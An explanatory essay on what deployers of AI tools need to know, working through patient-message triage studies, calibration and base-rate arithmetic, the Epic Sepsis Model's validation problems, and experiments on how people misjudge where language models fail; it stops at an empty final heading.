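# What deployers need to know about AI models, and what interpretability research tells them

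## What a deployer has to decide, and what information is on offer

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence use models that someone else built. A provider trains a model and sells access to it or gives it away. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, then uses it under its own authority on patients, loan applications or CVs. The deployer has to judge where the model works, how it goes wrong and how far to trust its confidence. The documentation that providers write about their models might help, as might interpretability research, which studies how models work inside.

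A hospital might consider buying a tool that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones. Growing numbers of patients write to their doctors through web portals and text lines, and their messages sit in an inbox among lab results and refill requests. Occasionally, one describes a stroke. A tool that moved that message to the top would be useful, but if it missed the message after staff had come to rely on its flags, it could be worse than having no tool.

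Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, ran more or less the test that such a hospital would want. They used 2,000 real messages from patients in three US states who were on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled the messages without seeing any tool's output and found a hazard in 165 of them, or 8.2 per cent. The researchers then ran thirteen tools on the same messages, from keyword rules and small classifiers to general-purpose language models instructed to err towards escalation. They also used 41 scenarios scripted by physicians, in which Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5 per cent of the hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 85.2 per cent. On the real messages, the two models caught 29.7 and 32.1 per cent. Both developers have since released newer models, which may do better, but a hospital that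 had bought either of these because of its scripted results would have made a bad mistake.

### Who decides, and about what

The company that sells the tool, the hospital that runs it and the patient who writes the message need different information. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a Mozilla study that drew on 59 people who build AI systems, separate builders from expert users such as hospitals, and both from the people whom a decision affects. They also observe that general-purpose models have pulled building and deploying apart: one organisation makes a model with no single purpose, and another brings the purpose. The patient picked neither, and is the one who suffers if the tool misses the stroke. (European law now attaches duties of its own to the deployer's role.)

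Sometimes provider and deployer are the same organisation. The Southern California Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' group, built its own message tool and has run it since March 2023. According to The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*, clinicians now read the most serious messages within 5 hours instead of 22, and the tool classifies 81 per cent of messages correctly, compared with 44 per cent for the old system. These figures are of limited use to another hospital. Accuracy across all messages doesn't show how many emergencies the tool misses. The group also set up a central hub of clinicians to handle messages, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, so some of the improvement may be due to the hub.

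So the deployer has to judge the model for one particular use. The hospital needs to know whether this tool, at this setting, catches enough of the emergencies in its own patients' messages, given the staff it has to read the flags. It doesn't need to know whether GPT-5.5 is good at medicine in general. Even the meaning of "urgent" varies from place to place. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians of different specialties, experience and regions disagree about it. No accepted scale of urgency exists outside emergency medicine, so the paper had to define its own, with six levels.

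### Capability limits and failure modes

A model's capability limits define which tasks it can do well enough for a given use, and under what conditions. Knowing them lets a deployer decide whether to use the model at all.

Deciding whether a tool flags messages "well enough" requires two measures. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it does not flag. Before the test, Basu and colleagues set a minimum of 80 per cent on both measures for use without a physician. Their reference point was the trial of an automatic eye-disease test that US regulators had authorised, which had slightly higher targets of above 85 per cent for sensitivity and above 82.5 per cent for specificity. No single tool reached the 80 per cent minimum on both measures, and neither did any of 217 combinations by vote or 156 two-stage chains.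 The best balanced single tool had a sensitivity of 59.4 per cent and a specificity of 59.2 per cent. None of the options tested was therefore capable enough to triage these messages without a physician.

A failure mode is a recurring kind of error, described together with the conditions that cause it. "Misses hazards when the patient writes in slang" would be a failure mode, and the hospital could respond by having a nurse read the messages that contain slang. If the hospital knew only the error rate, such as "misses seven hazards in ten", someone would have to read every message.

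The messaging study contains a hint of such a failure mode. The real messages had a lower reading level than the scripted ones, and 59.1 per cent of them contained colloquialisms, against 19.5 per cent of the scripted ones. Giving each language model eight similar, already labelled messages to consult raised the scores of Claude and GPT-5.5 to 100 per cent on the scripted cases, but lowered them to 21.8 and 26.1 per cent on the real messages. Colloquial wording is a plausible cause and the study's preferred explanation, but the two sets of messages differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the wording caused the failure.

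### Calibration and discrimination

Many tools attach a number to each output, and the deployer has to decide which numbers to act on. That depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if

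P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Y is the true label, Ŷ the label the model picks and P̂ its confidence in that label. Nobody can check this for every possible p with a finite number of cases, so the usual measure sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence and compares, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

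ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, accₘ is the share of answers in bin m that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence in that bin. Suppose the hospital's tool labels ten messages as urgent or not urgent, as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Message | Confidence in the label | Label right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
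| 2 | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes |
| 4 | 0.85 | no |
| 5 | 0.85 | yes |
| 6 | 0.80 | yes |
| 7 | 0.75 | yes |
| 8 | 0.70 | yes |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | no |

With bins 0.2 wide, messages 1 to 5 share a bin. Their average confidence is 0.90 and three of the five labels are right, a gap of 0.30. Messages 6 to 8 have an average confidence of 0.75 and all three labels are right, a gap of 0.25. Messages 9 and 10 have an average confidence of 0.55 and one label is right, a gap of 0.05. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.235.

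The example also shows two weaknesses of the measure. First, the single figure of 0.235 does not show that the tool is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the middle one. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) starts from this defect. Second, the result depends on the bins. If all ten messages go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.785 and the share right is 0.70, so the same tool's error falls to 0.085. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning generally makes a model look better calibrated than it is. A deployer who reads a low calibration error in a provider's document should ask for the plot behind it.

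Discrimination is a separate property, namely how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would turn a stated 80 per cent into 40 without changing the AUROC.

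This happens with real products. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. The two ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treat everyone above a 20 per cent risk, QRISK2 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham selects 206, nearly twice as many. In a newer comparison, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but two were clearly miscalibrated, with one overestimating risk and the other underestimating it.

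A deployer probably can't guess calibration from the type of model. Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were more accurate than their predecessors but also more overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported newer families that were both accurate and well calibrated. Good calibration in one hospital also doesn't guarantee good calibration in another, because patients, referral habits and measuring equipment differ. Van Calster and colleagues cite a heart-disease model from 18 European and American centres, where 31 per cent of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck 44 per cent had it, so one would expect the model's risk estimates to be too low there, but they were too high.

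That leaves local validation, which means testing the system on the deployer's own cases and takes a good deal of work. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. At the 8.2 per cent hazard rate of the Medicaid messages, a hospital would have to label about 2,400 messages to find 200 hazards. If the scores turn out to be poorly calibrated, the fix can be simple. Guo and colleagues got good results by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on labelled cases, which doesn't require knowing how the network works.

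Some tools avoid probabilities. Gatto and colleagues have a model compare messages two at a time, then sort the inbox by how often each message wins its comparisons. That may be all a clinician needs to decide what to read first. But some message always ranks first, even on a quiet day, so the order gives no basis for paging a doctor at night.

### Base rates, and which scores to act on

The chance that an alert is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are positive (here, the share of messages that are urgent). Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages and uses a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, far better than anything in the Medicaid test.

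| | 5 per cent urgent | 30 per cent urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 50 | 300 |
| Correct alerts (90 per cent of the urgent) | 45 | 270 |
| False alerts (10 per cent of the rest) | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 45 of 140, or 32 per cent | 270 of 340, or 79 per cent |

Both columns describe the same tool. A provider that tested it where 30 per cent of cases were urgent could truthfully report that four in five alerts are right. At a clinic where 5 per cent of cases are urgent, two in three alerts would be false, and staff might stop looking at them. In the messaging study's scripted scenarios, 65.9 per cent of cases were hazards, eight times the share among real messages.

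Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on tools for appendicitis in children, separates this choice from calibration and notes that the two are often confused. Suppose a missed emergency is 25 times as bad as a needless review, the ratio built into one of the systems that Basu and colleagues tested. If a message has probability p of being urgent, the expected harm is 25p from leaving it and 1 − p from reviewing it. Reviewing is better when 25p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. The choice still depends on calibration, because this threshold is right only if about 4 per cent of the messages given a 4 per cent probability are in fact urgent. The Permanente group made the same kind of choice less formally. In a passage of its published study that TechTarget quotes, the team explained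 that it had set the tool to accept more false alarms on the most serious labels, even though this worsened its scores on the usual metrics.

The Medicaid researchers count it as a success that two set-ups kept sensitivity high, provided clinicians read whatever the tools flagged. One of them, a simple word-based classifier with a low threshold, caught 85.5 per cent of hazards. But it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, and 9.7 per cent of those were hazards, compared with 8.2 per cent of all messages. Of the 271 it cleared, 12 were hazards, or 4.4 per cent. That is above the 3.8 per cent line, so by the 25-to-1 reckoning a clinician ought to read the cleared messages as well, though the whole test contained only 24 such misses and the true share could fall on either side of the line. Calling this usable seems generous. The tools that produced scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.61, and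 no choice of threshold can make up for a ranking that close to chance.

The general-purpose language models had no AUROC because, in the researchers' set-up, they returned only a flag and no score. A hospital would therefore have had no threshold to adjust. For the tools that returned probabilities, the researchers had fitted the calibration on separate messages, but it was still visibly off on the test messages.

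### What providers write down

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the model card, now the usual document for a model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They argued that people who wanted to use a trained model had no way to understand its systematic effects before deploying it. A model card is a record of one or two pages that accompanies the model. Its nine sections include intended use, the data used for testing, and results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with sex. It is meant for seven kinds of reader, including organisations deciding whether to adopt a model.

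The most useful part of a model card for a deployer may be the list of uses that the provider rules out. One example from Mitchell and colleagues is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most of the Medicaid messages were shorter than that, so a hospital that found such a line on a triage tool's card could have rejected the tool without reading further. The template also has a place for decision thresholds, but it has no prompt for calibration.

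A system card is a longer report that developed from the model card. Frontier laboratories, the developers of the most capable models, publish one when they release a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards developed around models with no single intended use, which the original model card template did not foresee. *EvalCards* (2025) makes the same criticism of model cards and adds that they have no dedicated structure for safety tests.

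The law requires a regulated product, such as a medical device, to come with instructions for use, which must explain how to operate the product and what its limits are. Because these instructions describe one product for one purpose, they are in principle much closer to what the hospital wants than a model card, which describes a model that might go into many products.

### What interpretability research can add

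All the evidence so far is behavioural, meaning it comes from running a model on cases and counting the results. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

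A deployer could certainly use that. Their examples include image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model scores well on a test set full of anglers' photographs, and the score alone doesn't reveal the problem. Examining the model's internals might reveal it, but so might testing the model on a few photographs of fish in water, if anyone thought to do so. Some people doubt that a deployer needs to know the mechanism at all.

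Interpretability research works from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its parts as it processes an input. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have built other tools for this reason, four of which come up often.

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property, say that a message describes an emergency. Its output is a score for that property on each input. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes pick up correlations, so the information may be present in the model without playing any part in its answer.
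- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations out of a large stock of features, with only a few active at a time. It outputs a list of the active features and their strengths, and people (or other models) then try to name each one from the texts that set it off.
- Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, for example by adding a direction that stands for "emergency". The output is the model's altered answer, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.
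- An attribution graph traces, for one particular input, how features in earlier layers contributed to later ones and finally to the answer. The output is a diagram of features joined by weighted arrows.

All of these need access to the model's internals. A hospital that rents a language model over the internet gets only text back, so it would depend on the provider, or on researchers with a copy of the model, to do the work and report the results. Much of what a hospital needs to know is also not inside the model. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat explanation as one part of transparency, along with the system's purpose, the origin of its data and the name of whoever is accountable.

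For any deployment, one can ask what the deployer needed to know, what it was told, and whether knowledge of the mechanism would have changed its decision. For the Medicaid messages, the deployer needed to know how often the tools miss a hazard described in those patients' own words. A buyer with only the scripted results would have had a badly wrong figure. Results on 2,000 labelled messages were enough to rule out unaided use, so that decision didn't require knowledge of the mechanism. Examining the language models' internals might still have shown why they missed the hazards they did, which the hospital would need to know to send only some of its messages to a nurse.

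## A sepsis alert that performed worse in the hospital than on paper

Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had tested it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but in its first hours sepsis looks like many other illnesses. Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 the company released the model to warn staff when a patient was about to develop sepsis.

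### What Epic told its customers

The model is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictive model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, to keep the model from fitting quirks of its training data. The inputs come from the patient's electronic record: age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

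Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). Epic's internal documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Customers had access to this confidential documentation, and Epic says hospital administrators could also look up the full formula and the inputs.

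### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ failure that occurred within six hours of each other.

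The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was also poor. Michigan's alert threshold was 6. The study reports the totals, alerts and missed cases at that threshold, and the other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

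The alert fired in 18 per cent of hospitalisations and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Its precision, the share of alerts that were right, was 843 in 6,971, or 12 per cent. The base rate gives the same figure. Of every 100 hospitalisations, 6.6 involved sepsis, and the model flagged a third of those and 17 per cent of the rest, so about 2.2 of its 18.1 alerts were right. Staff who looked only at each patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they looked again whenever the score passed 6, to find sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to examine 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

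The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. In a passage that Fierce Healthcare quotes, the researchers wrongly described this as 7 per cent of the septic patients whom a clinician had missed, and the error has been widely repeated. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60 per cent of the 1,709 septic patients without an alert did get timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. Treatment therefore came late for roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. However, only one alert in 38 was for such a patient.

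Epic replied that Michigan had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team prepared to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. This defence is weak because Michigan's threshold of six is within the range Epic suggested, a higher threshold could only have missed more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. In a later study covered by EHRIntelligence, researchers tried higher thresholds and got fewer false alarms, but they missed too many cases and detected sepsis later.

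### Why the reported figure did not transfer

Epic's calculations were correct, as Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, said at the time. He attributed the performance gap to differences in how Epic and the study had defined sepsis and its onset.

Epic's developers had counted patients as sepsis cases if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. They had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on such data learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed are rarely labelled as cases, though an alert would help them most.

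The result also depends on which scores the evaluation includes. Since each patient gets several scores an hour, evaluators usually take the highest one up to some cut-off time. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score goes up at a quarter past two. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation with its cut-off at three would credit the model with predicting sepsis 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had acted before the score moved, a problem researchers call label leakage.

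In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of shock) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then moved the cut-off.

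| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Until the criteria or the first such order, whichever came earlier | 0.47 | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

At one hospital, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.87, and Epic's range falls between those figures. Before clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

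More than half of the drop in the re-analysis probably occurred because sepsis is harder to predict early on, when the record contains less, and not because of the antibiotic input. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders among its inputs. Its AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. The AUROC of Epic's model fell most when the cut-off came before the blood culture, rather than before antibiotics. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

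Epic responded to the re-analysis by saying that hospitals had published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, did report that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alert. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients didn't get antibiotics any sooner. An alert with a poor AUROC may still help, if only by prompting someone to take a second look, but the benefit is harder to count on at other hospitals.

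Hospitals also differ in their patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7 per cent, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular hospital.

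### The revised model

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. That definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus that looks for organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose it. Epic also replaced the regression with a large collection of decision trees, which are harder to interpret than a list of weights.

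The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed over 227,091 encounters at four health systems, which had each first tuned it on their own records. For the comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alert caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

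| Site | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13 per cent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26 per cent |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25 per cent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20 per cent |

The original model had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites. The new model also keeps most of its accuracy when it is judged only on scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Even so, about three in four alerts were false at the best site. In the first hour, the model also gives no reliable score until a blood count is back. For that reason, the analysis left out 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

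Other evaluations show how much a model's reported score still depends on the evaluation method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency patients who went home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so a model can get a good overall score by ranking them low, even if it is little help on the wards.

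Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took one peak score per hospitalisation. When they checked each hour whether sepsis followed the score within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62. Precision fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The peak score is a reasonable guide for a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, but the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert will experience.

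None of these studies can show whether the alert finds patients whom clinicians overlook. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a septic patient who was never treated isn't counted as a case. It may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

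### Why a hospital has to test for itself

The thresholds in the table of four sites are a strong argument for local validation. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60 per cent of cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so it would have missed more cases, probably many more, if it had copied Emory's setting. Hospitals also can't choose a threshold by taking the score at face value, because it isn't a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk.

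Mass General Brigham sensibly tested the model before considering using its alert. For more than five months, the model stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes without showing it to anyone, and the researchers compared the scores with what happened to the patients. This takes people who can query hospital records and agree on a definition of sepsis, and a small hospital may not have any. An editorial published with the 2021 study and quoted by Fierce Healthcare urged health systems to support such data scientists just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

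A local test can also make a model look better than it is. If Michigan had included scores from the whole stay, it would have gotten 0.87 and could have concluded that the model was even better than Epic had said. The test has to leave out scores from after a clinician has acted, because the alert is no longer useful by then.

### Which facts would have changed the decision

A hospital that considered the original model in 2019 needed to know how many septic patients it would flag before staff had noticed them, and how many false alerts would come with each. It had an AUROC from other hospitals, under a definition that tied onset to the clinician's own actions. A reader who knew about that definition could have seen that the figure answered a different question. Epic says that information on the model's training was on its customer website, so some hospitals may have had the relevant facts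 without seeing what followed from them. (A later US rule on labels for such tools dealt with disclosures of this sort.)

The list of inputs is the only fact here about the model's mechanism. In a logistic regression, the inputs and their weights are the whole mechanism, so nobody needed a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Anyone who saw antibiotics on the list could have wondered whether the model was just following the doctors, and could have run Kamran and colleagues' test several years before they published it in 2024. A result like Michigan's would have given a hospital good reason not to pay for the alert, or at least not to rely on it.

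But the list of inputs could not have replaced the test. The new version also uses medications and procedures as inputs, but leaving out the scores from after the clinicians' first orders lowered its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four sites. A hospital that rejected any model with treatments among its inputs would rightly have rejected the original, but it would probably have made a mistake by rejecting the new version too.

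Many organisations kept using the original model after the evidence was public. All four health systems in the 2026 study, Michigan included, had used it for live alerts until they switched to the new one. Michigan apparently switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

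## Whether people can tell which tasks a model will fail

The Epic model performed only one task, so a hospital could test it on that task. A general-purpose language model can attempt almost any written task, and users give it many that nobody has tested it on, so they have to guess whether it will do well. A 2023 experiment suggested that professionals can guess badly, even about work they know.

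### An experiment with consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks modelled on their daily work. The study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. At that time, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional performance.

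Senior people at the firm helped design two sets of tasks. The researchers tried the tasks on GPT-4, the most capable model available, and revised them until GPT-4 could do one set but not the other. About half of the consultants got the set that GPT-4 could do. It had 18 steps in launching a new shoe, such as listing shoe ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release.

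The other half got a business case about which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 came to the wrong conclusion when it was given the instructions, the data and the interviews.

Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. The consultants' results could affect their bonuses.

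| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82 per cent | 91 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Brand case: share correct | 84.5 per cent | 70.6 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants did the shoe tasks better and about 25 per cent faster with GPT-4, and those who had done worst at the start gained most. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without training could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the training helped consultants avoid mistakes.

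Perhaps the most worrying result is that graders found consultants who had used GPT-4 more persuasive, even among those whose recommendation was wrong. The graders didn't know the right answer and judged only how clear and coherent the argument was. A manager who judged the work by its reasoning would have been less likely to catch the mistake if the consultant had used GPT-4.

### Why the consultants did not see the boundary

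Both sets of tasks were familiar to the consultants and about equally complex by human standards. The researchers call the boundary of what a model can do a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 also wrote just as fluently when it was wrong. Developers offered no guidance on how best to use such models, so people learned by trial and error. The researchers themselves needed several rounds of tests to place their tasks on either side of the boundary.

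The experiment measured the consultants' answers, not their expectations, so it is indirect evidence that they couldn't tell which tasks GPT-4 would fail. Some may have suspected that GPT-4 was weak at this kind of case and still checked its work too little. Most of those with GPT-4 also got the case right, so they must have overruled the model or steered it to a better answer. Because the researchers picked a single case that GPT-4 failed, the 19-point fall doesn't show how often this will happen in ordinary work.

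### What people expect after seeing a few answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people in an online survey to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

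Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that would. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the judgements, predicted fairly well whether people would change their minds (AUROC 0.81). It predicted that they would do so after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones. People who see a model fail an easy question tend to doubt it on hard ones too, while a right answer to an easy question hardly affects what they expect on hard ones.

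This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it is unreliable for language models. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, solved a problem about consumption and saving but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. In a puzzle about a football team, it worked out where one player ended up, but it then failed an almost identical puzzle about another player.

A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees B solve a hard calculus problem might well trust it with all three tasks. If the work is split equally among the three, a third of B's answers will be wrong. Someone who sees that A can do only arithmetic, and gives it nothing else, will get no wrong answers.

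To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers scored eight models by how well people's expectations fitted the models' actual answers. For each question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. Someone with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α / (1 + α), by the same reasoning that set the threshold for reviewing urgent messages. An α of 1 means using the model when it is more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 means requiring 99 per cent confidence.

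At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst, 0.466. At 99 per cent the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. This seems plausible because a better model gives people more right answers to generalise from. But the difference at 99 per cent is tiny, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT estimated.

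The scores themselves are more striking than how the models rank. At the 99 per cent threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people would give the model about a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly, and this is roughly true of all eight models.

### What readers take from an answer

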